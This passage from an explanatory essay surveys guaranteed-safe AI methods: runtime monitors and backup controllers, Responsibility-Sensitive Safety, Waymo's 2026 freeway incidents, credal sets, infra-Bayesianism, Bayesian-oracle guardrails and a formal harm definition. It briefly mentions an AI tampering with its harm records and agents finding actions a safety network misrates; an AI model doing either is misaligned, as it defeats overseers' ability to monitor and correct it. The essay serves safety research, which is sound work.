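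Under this requirement, the controller has to stay away from the edge of D even where crossing it would do no harm. The requirement also covers only departures from D that the model can represent. A proof could establish that the controller rarely overheats a line, but it can't bound the probability of a kind of event the modellers left out. To detect those events, developers need to monitor the world while the system runs.

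### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor compares incoming observations with the assumptions of the proof. Dalrymple wanted monitors to track the sensor readings and estimates on which the certificate depends, and Ammann retained monitoring in the 2026 thesis as an additional layer of defence. Operators can't always switch the system off when the monitor raises an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the controller of a self-driving car in use would be unsafe, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. For a car, the University of York describes two ways of doing this: a human driver takes over, or the vehicle reaches a "minimum risk condition", which might mean stopping on the hard shoulder.

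The backup takes over when the main system's assumptions may have failed, so its proof must rest on weaker assumptions. This is feasible only if the backup has an easier task. In the driving example of Dalrymple and colleagues, the main system obeys a full set of rules in specified scenarios, while the backup maintains a smaller set of core safety requirements outside those scenarios.

The switch also has to happen while the backup can still recover. Dalrymple described a design for this called the black-box simplex architecture. Before the main controller takes each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup would very likely be able to recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once instead. It should be able to recover from that point because the verifier checked this before allowing the previous action. The same argument applies at every step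 if the backup could have recovered at the start, so nobody has to analyse the main controller. But each check establishes only that recovery is very likely, so the small chances of failure can add up over many steps.

The verifier in this design uses the world model to predict what each action will do. If the model contains no ice, the verifier will approve actions that are dangerous on ice. The design therefore still needs a monitor that compares the model with reality, and that monitor can itself miss the moment when the system leaves the context set. If ε limits the risk while the assumptions hold, the overall risk is at most:

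ε + P(the assumptions fail and the monitor misses it) + P(the monitor notices but the backup fails)

Suppose ε is one in a million per trip for a driverless car. The car leaves its context set on one trip in 1,000, the monitor misses 1% of these departures, and the backup fails after 0.1% of the departures that the monitor catches. The terms for failures inside the context set, missed departures and backup failures are then about 1, 10 and 1 in a million. Missed departures account for most of the total, so proving a smaller ε would barely reduce it.

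Monitors are especially likely to miss a departure from the assumed conditions if they share a weakness with the controller. If both rely on the same cameras, fog can hide traffic cones from both. Other assumptions cannot be checked until it is too late. For example, a car cannot measure in advance how hard the driver in front will brake.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

That driver's braking is a central assumption in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash. In the middle of a crowded freeway, for example, a car has nowhere to go if a car beside it swerves into it. The researchers therefore aimed to prove that a self-driving car would never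 cause a crash, given reasonable limits on how other road users behave.

Their rule for following another car shows how this works. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. In the worst case that the rule allows for, the front car brakes at its maximum rate b_max. The rear car accelerates at a rate a_max throughout its response time and then brakes at only b_min. The two cars won't collide if the gap between them is at least:

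d = v_r ρ + ½a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

(If this is negative, the required gap is zero.) The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is half a second, a_max is 2 m/s², b_min is 5 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The gap must then be at least 55 metres.

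If the driver in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a car that keeps this gap won't run into the one ahead. The main advantage of defining I by assumptions is that nobody has to estimate how often drivers brake hard. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, its braking distance is close to zero, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 111 metres. With a gap of 55 metres, the rear car hits the wreck at about 85 km/h if it behaves as badly as the rule allows. The theorem is still true because its assumptions exclude such a sudden stop.

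A result of this kind is more useful to a court deciding who was at fault than to passengers who want to know how likely they are to be hurt. Working out that likelihood also requires an estimate of how often other road users exceed the assumed limits. Raising the limits includes more behaviour in the context set, but raising b_max to 10 m/s² increases the required gap to 66 metres, and in heavy traffic other drivers may keep moving into it.

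### The Waymo freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. These incidents show how hard it can be to keep a system inside a boundary, though they didn't test a formal proof.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes six events on two days in April. In each, Waymo's cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled the driving system on 3,871 vehicles by updating its software.

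Waymo said that in the May incidents its system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, but it did not specify how many cars each cause applied to. The first cause is the missed departure described above. With the second, a car could detect the boundary and still cross it because another requirement ranked higher. A specification that includes "stay inside the context set" must therefore also define what happens when that requirement conflicts with another. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such conflicts in their driving example by using a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority.

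According to the filing with NHTSA, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also found better ways to identify planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down on suspicion is sensible when the monitor is unreliable, and advance information about closures can help even when the cameras miss a sign.

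Waymo's driverless cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company reported no injuries or collisions in these incidents. Its overall crash record is good, but that record is an average over all types of road.

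Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. This removed all freeways from the operating domain, although the main problem was construction zones. A freeway ban was probably easier to enforce, because a car can tell from a map whether it is on a freeway. To obey a ban on construction zones alone, the cars would have had to recognise those zones, and their ability to do so was in doubt. The same difficulty arises whenever developers exclude a condition from I. The exclusion makes the proof easier, but it protects people only if the system can detect the condition or avoid it some other way.

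### Risk outside the verified set

Developers can also try to measure the risk outside the part they have verified. He et al. propose choosing a set of scenarios, Ω, in which formal methods can prove that the system never fails. A scenario here is a whole sequence of events, so it contains more detail than a context usually does. Developers would then use statistics to show that failures outside Ω add less than θ to the average failure rate.

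Their Theorem 1 states that this is true if:

simulated failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The developers measure the simulated failure rate on a sample of scenarios outside Ω. The sampling error is the difference between that rate and the one they would find with unlimited simulations. The system error is the effect of any differences between the simulated and real AI systems, and the environment error is the effect of any differences between the simulated and real environments.

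The short proof starts with the true risk outside Ω, replaces the real surroundings with the simulated ones, and adds the size of the resulting change. It then does the same for the AI system and for the finite sample. Because each step adds the full size of the change, the total can't be less than the true risk. The theorem only identifies which errors matter, so the developers still have to find an upper limit for each.

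The condition should also weight the failure rate outside Ω by the share of scenarios that lie there. Suppose 1% of all scenarios lie outside Ω and the system fails in 1% of those. These failures add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, but the theorem as printed seems to use the unweighted failure rate among the sampled scenarios, which is 1%. The inequality still holds, but the sampling error then never shrinks to zero, and the bound stays close to 2% however many simulations the developers run. A later proof in the paper's supplement includes the weighting.

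That later proof shows that verifying Ω usually reduces the sampling error, because the developers can concentrate their simulations on the remaining scenarios. If Ω contains 99% of scenarios, 10,000 simulations outside it are as informative as about a million drawn from all scenarios. But the equations also show that the system error and the environment error don't change, so the result depends just as much on the simulator's accuracy. The system never fails inside Ω, so mistakes about how often those scenarios occur had no effect on the estimated failure rate even before Ω was verified.

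The environment error looks the hardest to limit. If the simulator never generates cones across a freeway at night, the simulated failure rate will omit any failures in that scenario, however many simulations the developers run. The environment error would then include all the risk from such closures, and the developers would have to allow for it without having seen the problem. He and colleagues suggest estimating how the frequencies of scenarios differ between the simulator and the real world. That requires real examples, which are scarce for the unusual scenarios that Ω is likely to leave out. Even with good limits on all the errors, θ limits only the average risk.

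The bound can also go out of date. He and colleagues assume that most features of the surroundings change slowly, so developers can update the simulator infrequently. But a single update to the AI system can change its behaviour a great deal, so developers would have to verify the bound again after each one. He and colleagues propose faster sampling methods to keep up with these updates, but they know of no effective solution that anyone has implemented. Under their scheme, Waymo would have needed a new bound for the software it installed in June before it sent the cars back onto the freeway.

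## What the probability is taken over

An outcome can be uncertain because of chance in the world, randomness inside the AI system, or ignorance about which world model is true. On the power grid, a transformer may fail at an unpredictable time, which is chance in the world. The AI controller adds randomness if it draws random numbers to choose between two lines. An ageing line either sags dangerously at 90°C or it doesn't, so if engineers put the probability that it does at 10%, that number reflects their ignorance about the line.

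A verifier can account for the controller's randomness exactly, because the program specifies the probabilities. For transformer failures, it can use the rates in the world model. Ignorance about the world model itself is harder to account for, because that model is supposed to supply the probabilities.

### Three readings of the bound

Suppose engineers are considering an action and have two world models. They have 99% credence (degree of belief) in a model where the action never causes harm, and 1% credence in a model where it causes harm half the time. Write w(m) for the credence in model m and r(m) for the risk if m is true. "The risk is at most ε" could then mean any of these:

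- Averaged over models: the sum of w(m) × r(m) is at most ε. Here the sum is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%.
- Worst case: r(m) is at most ε for every model in the set. Here the largest risk is 50%.
- True model: r(m*) is at most ε, where m* is the real but unknown model. Here the risk is either 0 or 50%, and the engineers don't know which.

With a threshold of 1%, the action passes on average and fails in the worst case. The people affected presumably care most about the risk under the true model, but nobody can calculate it directly. If the true model is in the set, a worst-case bound also applies to it. An average can be low even when the risk is high under one model or in one context.

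The average also doesn't show whether failures cluster. If 1,000 towns take the action and each has an independent 0.5% chance of harm, about five will be harmed. In the engineers' example, the expected number is also five, but there is a 99% chance that no town is harmed and a 1% chance that about 500 are.

Ignorance also differs from chance in that evidence can reduce it. After ten harmless trials, the credence in the dangerous model falls from 1% to about one in 100,000, and the average risk falls to about one in 200,000. The worst-case risk stays at 50% until somebody removes the dangerous model from the set.

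Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system, a developer can use a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them. One developer could therefore report a probability of 0.5% and another 50% for the same action and evidence, without either making a mistake.

### Credal sets

Averaging over models requires a credence for each one, and sometimes nobody can justify those credences. Human behaviour is a common example, since there is no past data on how aggressively people will drive once they are used to self-driving cars. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

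One way to express it is to use a set of probability distributions and treat all of them as possible. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, and convex means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member.

Suppose a district loses power if a line fails and too many households then ignore a request to use less electricity. The line fails on one evening in 1,000, according to good records. The probability that too many households ignore the request is between 2% and 30%, and nobody can narrow it further. The risk for the evening is between 0.002% and 0.03%. If the threshold is 0.02%, the plan fails, because the verifier has to use the upper end. If the engineers had used the midpoint of 16%, they would have calculated a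 risk of 0.016% and the plan would have passed.

The verifier only has to check the two ends of this range, because the risk under any mixture in between is a weighted average of the risks at the two ends.

If we express ignorance by making all the possibilities equally likely, the result depends on how we describe them. Suppose households take between one and ten minutes to respond. If every time in that range is equally likely, there is a 56% chance that they take more than five minutes. If instead every speed between 0.1 and 1 responses per minute is equally likely, the chance is 11%. Dalrymple gave a general version of this argument in an appendix to his thesis. Some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, and some don't even have a natural way to define "uniform". He still used a single number when his game-theoretic model needed the probability of an accident with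 mainstream AI. He set it at 50%, based on a technical argument that this is the "least confident" value.

With a credal set K(C) for each context C, ARIA's guarantee becomes:

For every C in I and every P in K(C): P(trajectory is unsafe | AI system, C) ≤ ε

This requires the bound to hold for every value the unknown probabilities could take, just as the original formula requires it to hold for every context. Known probabilities are still treated as probabilities within each member of K(C). Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Ammann kept that aim in the 2026 thesis, which includes "imprecise probabilistic models" among the directions in which the programme hopes to extend verification.

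### Infra-Bayesianism

Dalrymple's thesis noted that two groups had independently found much the same mathematical structure for this purpose. One group was studying the semantics of programs, and the other, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, was working on AI safety. Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, is about agents that learn. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) presented it as a remedy for the problem that a Bayesian agent's hypotheses may not include the true world.

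A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a credence, and updates those credences to a posterior as it makes observations. Most of the reassuring theorems assume that the prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true hypothesis a credence above zero. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, argues that this assumption is extremely unrealistic. The real world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, and it contains the agent itself, along with other agents that may be modelling that agent.

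In Gelb's example of what can go wrong, an agent assumes it is watching a biased coin. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each run, about two-thirds of all the results so far match that run, so the agent gives a probability of about two-thirds to an outcome that won't appear in the next run. More data doesn't help, because each run of mistakes is longer than the one before.

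An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can be credal sets, which leave parts of the world undescribed. The agent judges each action by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set and picks the action with the highest such value. Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet about two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent called Omega chooses which question to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, and the player may refuse to bet.

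Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has a 50% chance of being right about whichever question Omega asks, so he expects to gain five cents. But Omega is good at predicting both the correct answers and Bob's. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one he will get wrong. If Omega predicts perfectly, Bob loses about 48 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet loses money under some member of the set, while refusing always yields zero, so she refuses.

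An agent that makes a series of decisions also needs a rule for updating its set of probability distributions. If it only updated each distribution and then took the worst case, it could abandon a good plan halfway through, even if the plan had allowed for everything it observed. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by recording the value they would have obtained if they had observed something else. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that each member of the set has a scaled probability distribution and an offset that stores this value.

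Researchers have proved how well such learners can do in "bandit" problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options and observes the results. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, replaced the usual probability distribution for each option with a credal set. Appel and Kosoy (2025) renamed these problems "robust bandits" in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In each round, the learner picks an option and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The learner's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the total it could guarantee on average if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

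In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published an efficient learner for a case where rewards and constraints are linear. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so its average shortfall per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably don't exist.

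These results still assume that one of the hypotheses is true, but that hypothesis doesn't have to describe the world completely. For example, "between 2% and 30% of requests fail" can be true even if nobody has an accurate model of a single household. That is a much weaker assumption than that the list includes an exact model of the world. But low regret over many rounds still allows bad mistakes in the early ones, so it doesn't limit the probability of a disaster that can happen only once.

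### When the set is too wide

The obvious objection to worst-case reasoning is that a wide enough set of models rules out every action. If the set for the grid includes a model where any switching order can start a chain of failures, every order has a worst-case risk close to 100%. If it also includes a model where the grid collapses unless someone intervenes, the verifier would reject every controller, even one that gives no orders. Worst-case planning can also do harm when it leaves some actions open. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mention experiments from 2003 in which always planning for the worst case did more harm than good.

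Aryal and colleagues measured this downside with what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a safe world, the options have no other effects. In a risky world, the more frequently rewarded option also sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The agent has ordinary credences about which option is rewarded more often, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a 99% or 1% credence that the world was risky.

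| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with 99% credence | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with 1% credence | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with 1% credence | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a bad prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The comparison in risky worlds slightly favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agent that lost had a prior that was about as wrong as it could be. The designers also knew about the trap and included it in the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses. Otherwise, the agent would have had no reason to avoid it.

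One reply to the objection is to give a far-fetched model a small credence instead of treating it the same as the other models in the set. If the model predicts disaster whatever the controller does, it makes every option worse by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which option is best. But this doesn't help when the guarantee sets an absolute threshold. A 1% credence in an unavoidable collapse makes the risk of every option at least 1%, so no option can meet a threshold of one in ten thousand.

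Developers could instead count only the harm that the controller adds compared with doing nothing, as Ammann's thesis allows. Inaction then has zero risk under every model, so it always passes, but the change doesn't help any useful action pass.

To get a useful controller approved, developers need evidence that narrows the set of models. If they can't find any, the verifier is arguably right to reject every useful controller, because nobody knows enough to promise that one is safe. Removing alarming models just to get a pass would make the guarantee worthless. The remaining problem is how to remove models in a principled way and limit the chance of removing the true one.

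### The Bayesian oracle

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action just before an AI system takes it and blocks the action if the risk could be too high. They chose to check actions during operation because the number of possible inputs is astronomical, while the safety of one particular action may be easier to assess. They aim to bound the risk under the true model, using only quantities that a machine-learning system could estimate.

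A committee of wise people illustrates the idea. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the result may be lower than the estimate of the member who is right. If it always adopts the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the risk. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail should also consider how plausible each one is.

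#### Independent data

The simpler of their two results is for data that consist of independent observations from a fixed source. For each model, multiply its posterior credence by the risk it predicts. The model with the highest product is the "cautious but plausible" one, and its predicted risk serves as the bound. Here is an example with three models:

| Model | Credence | Predicted risk | Product |
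|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The average risk is 5.6% and the worst case is 20%. Model B has the highest product, so the bound is 10%.

Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough observations, this bound is never below the risk under the true model. As the data accumulate, the credence in the true model approaches 100%, so at some point it overtakes every other model for good. Let w* and r* be the true model's credence and risk, and w′ and r′ those of the model with the highest product. Then:

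w* × r′ ≥ w′ × r′ ≥ w* × r*

The left-hand inequality holds because the true model has the highest credence, and the right-hand one holds because w′ × r′ is the highest product. Dividing by w* gives r′ ≥ r*, as required.

In the table, the bound is correct if A or B is the true model. If C is true, the real risk is 20% and the bound of 10% is too low, because there isn't yet enough data to favor C over A and B. The theorem proves that some number of observations is sufficient but doesn't specify the number, so a guardrail can't determine whether it has enough. It may need many observations if two models make nearly the same predictions.

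#### Dependent data

Observations from a working AI system are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The credence in the true model may then never reach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of it ever dropping below δ times its prior is at most δ. For example, if the prior is 1% and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the credence never falls below 0.01%.

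The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the credence in the true model doesn't rise, on average, from one observation to the next. This quantity is like the price of a share that nobody can expect to make money on. If such a share had more than a one-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting price, an investor could make an expected profit by buying it and selling at that price.

The guardrail can therefore ignore models whose credence has fallen low enough. It ranks the models by credence and keeps on its list each model whose credence is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the true model stays on the list forever. In that case, the highest risk predicted by any model on the list is an upper bound on the risk under the true model, at all times and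 in all contexts.

In the engineers' two-model example, suppose δ is 10% and α is 0.09%. At first, both models are on the list and the bound is 50%. After four harmless trials, the credence in the dangerous model has fallen to 0.06%, so it drops off the list and the bound becomes zero. If the dangerous model is true, this happens only if four trials in a row are harmless by luck. The probability of that is one in 16, or about 6%, which is within the 10% that the theorem allows.

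In this example, a guardrail with a bound of 50% would block the trials that could lower the bound. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a setting where the harm would be minor, or a person who already knows how to act safely.

#### The true model's prior

Both results require the true model to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise, in which a coin is fair but the agent considers only two equal and opposite biases. Suppose these are 90% heads and 90% tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased model by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Whenever heads are five ahead, the agent is more than 99.99% sure that the coin favours heads. With a fair coin, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the agent keeps becoming almost certain of one false model and then of the other.

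If the observations are independent, credence at least concentrates on the models whose predictive accuracy is closest to the true model's. But a model can predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

Developers could consider a huge range of models to try to make sure that the true one is included. Cohen and Hutter give the example of all models that a computer could, in a certain sense, approximate, which they think is broad enough to make the assumption innocuous. But credences have to add up to 100%, so a huge range leaves very little for each model. A common choice is to halve the prior for every extra bit in a model's description. A model that takes 1,000 bits to describe then has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller. With such a small α, almost any alarming model that fits the data would stay on the list, and the bound would be close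 to 100% for most actions.

This is the main reason the bound can be loose. Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler formula that avoids the list. It divides the highest product of credence and risk by δ times the true model's prior. If δ and the prior are both 1%, the formula multiplies that product by 10,000, and the result is often above 100% and therefore useless.

A long list does help the guardrail block some kinds of harm that nobody has seen before. Suppose one model predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when the system's records will show harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish these models, so a small enough α keeps both on the list. If the true model classifies tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

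#### The experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit" with ten options. Each option has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of present features that are on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The actual reward varies randomly around the average, and if it exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The options with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

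Each guardrail blocked any option whose estimated risk of an explosion was above a cut-off. For comparison, one guardrail used the true model, which a real guardrail would not have, and another used the average over all models. With a strict cut-off, the true-model guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the averaging one allowed none. With a cut-off of 10%, even the true-model guardrail often failed to prevent an explosion, which is unsurprising because 25 choices with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one.

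With α close to zero, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

The theorem applies only to very small values of α. Since each hidden list has a prior of one in 1,024, a 99% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00001. For larger values, the estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem promises, but this was due to less dangerous options, where an overestimate matters less. For options with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an estimate that was too low. In this experiment, the guardrail was useful mainly for values of α where it had no meaningful guarantee.

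In a real system, calculating the posterior would take a great deal of computing power, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate it with a neural network, which would add errors of its own. They ask how developers could be sure that an agent hasn't learned to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter had already used similar mathematics to make an agent cautious in its own choices, rather than to check someone else's actions. Their agent lists its most credible world models until they cover a fraction β of its total credence, then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

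To decide when to hand over to the mentor, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to its credences. It hands over if, under those models, the mentor would do better than the agent's own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. This is a practical answer to the objection that a wide set of world models rules out every plan, but it works only if there is a mentor who can act safely and in time.

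The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example the controller switching off both northern lines at once. With the true model in the agent's set of hypotheses, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true model, and c is the ratio of a particular false model's prior to w. This false model matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

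Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the false model therefore stays on the agent's list, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else or ask the mentor. The theorem only requires that a program with limited time and memory could recognise E, so nobody has to describe E to the agent or tell it that E is bad.

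The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is one in 1,000, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could make all the decisions for an initial period, which would raise the credence in the true model and so relax this requirement. The theorem doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so the agent is just as reluctant to be the first to do something wonderful. The theorem also doesn't protect against events that have already happened or that the mentor causes.

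In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor, as in one example where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the agent learns to pick the larger reward more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter don't say how long this takes. They explain that no general limit on regret is possible in environments with traps, where a single mistake can do permanent damage. Their agent can also be computed in practice only with very simple sets of models.

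For each action, Bengio and colleagues' bound gives a number that a verifier can compare with ε. The bound works with any agent, but it requires a definition of harm or data about it. Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires no definition of harm, but it applies only to agents built to their design. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might also help limit their guardrail's excessive caution.

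Both approaches assume that one of the hypotheses is a complete and exactly true model of the world. Infra-Bayesianism tries to weaken this assumption. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem, partly because a full model of the world would be too large to work with. Kosoy's partial hypotheses seem a natural way to get such bounds, but Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that learning with them may also be too slow unless the problem has a very convenient structure.

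## Defining an acceptable outcome

ARIA's guarantee limits the probability of an unsafe trajectory, so someone has to define "unsafe" precisely enough for a verifier to use. Dalrymple's example of such a definition limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been fine if the controller had done nothing.

### The harm formula

In symbols, Dalrymple's example is:

E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

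- Ω contains all the ways the unknowns could turn out, and ω is one of them, such as a year in which a certain tree falls on a certain line.
- S is the slot in the world model where the controller goes. The formula compares two versions of the same year ω, one with the AI controller in the slot and one with a controller that does nothing.
- ∃v means "there is at least one person v", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The expression in the large brackets is therefore true if at least one person comes to harm with the AI controller but not without it.
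- E is the expected value, which is again a probability because the expression is either true or false. It has to be below one in ten thousand.

This differs from limiting the total risk. Suppose that without the controller, there is a 1% chance that a blackout harms someone this year. The controller prevents all of those blackouts but has a 0.02% chance of harming someone who would otherwise have been fine. It cuts the total risk fiftyfold but still fails, because 0.02% is twice the limit and the formula doesn't subtract the harm the controller prevents.

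The formula also doesn't count victims. Suppose two controllers each have a 0.005% chance of causing harm, but one would harm a single person and the other a million. The expected number of victims is 0.00005 for the first and 50 for the second, yet both pass. Developers could instead set a separate limit for each size of accident, using what is known as a societal risk curve, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention. The formula ignores severity too, because "Harmed" is either true or false. If a household would have lost power for an hour anyway and the controller cuts it off for a month, the household is harmed in both versions of the year, so the difference doesn't affect the result.

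Whether a controller passes depends on what "do nothing" means. For a power grid, it could mean sending no orders, leaving the last settings in place, or letting human operators take over. If nobody sends any orders, the whole region might lose power within hours, and everyone would come to harm. Against that baseline, even a controller that blacked out the region on purpose would pass, though it would fail if the baseline were human operators taking over.

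The comparison also requires information that no experiment can provide. Suppose a resident has a 0.1% chance of being harmed in a year, with or without the controller. If the same storms would harm the resident in both cases, the controller never causes additional harm and the formula gives zero. If entirely different events would harm the resident in each case, the formula gives 0.1%, ten times the limit. A trial can measure both percentages, but it can't observe the same resident in the same year both with and without the controller, so the world model has to supply the probability that the resident would be harmed in both cases.

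Small side effects cause another difficulty. A controller's orders might delay a train by a minute, causing a different passenger to slip on the icy platform. Over a long enough period, such effects will almost certainly harm someone who would otherwise have been unharmed, even if just as many people escape harm because of them. Read literally, the formula would then reject nearly every controller that does anything. Modellers could leave such effects out of the world model, but Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include every effect that matters to the specification.

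The formula also leaves "Harmed" undefined. In the accessible edition of his thesis, Dalrymple used "Injured" as the example instead, which is easier to define but excludes someone whose business fails after a week without power. He also wanted the specification language to handle regret, which would let developers compare a controller with the best alternative as well as with inaction.

### A causal definition of harm

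In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition based on causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine some of them from others. To find out what would have happened if the controller had acted differently, we change its action in the model and recalculate everything that depends on it, keeping everything else the same. Roughly, taking action A rather than B causes outcome X rather than Y if Y would have followed had the controller taken B.

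The definition adds two things to the model. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is. There is also a default utility, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. An action x causes harm if:

1. the utility of the actual outcome is below the default, and
2. some other action x′ would have caused an outcome with a higher utility.

Suppose a storm has damaged the grid and the controller has three options. Here is what each would mean for one household, with utilities chosen for illustration:

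| Action | Result for the household | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the district | Six-hour outage | 0.4 |
| Start the reserve station | Ten-minute outage | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | Two-day outage as the whole grid fails | 0.1 |

Let the default utility be 0.8, since households normally expect only short outages. The controller cuts off the district, which gives a utility of 0.4. This is below the default, and starting the reserve station would have given a utility of 0.9. Both conditions hold, so the controller caused harm.

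If there were no reserve station, the only alternative would be to do nothing, which is worse. The second condition would fail, so cutting off the district would not count as harm. If the household had agreed to outages of up to eight hours in exchange for cheap electricity, the default might be 0.3. The first condition would then fail, and the controller would cause no harm even with a reserve station available.

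The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to do the best thing for them. If the controller starts the reserve station and the household gets 0.9, the controller causes no harm, even if a more expensive action would have prevented the outage. But someone has to choose the default, and in this example that choice can make a harmful action count as harmless, so a power company would have an interest in setting it low.

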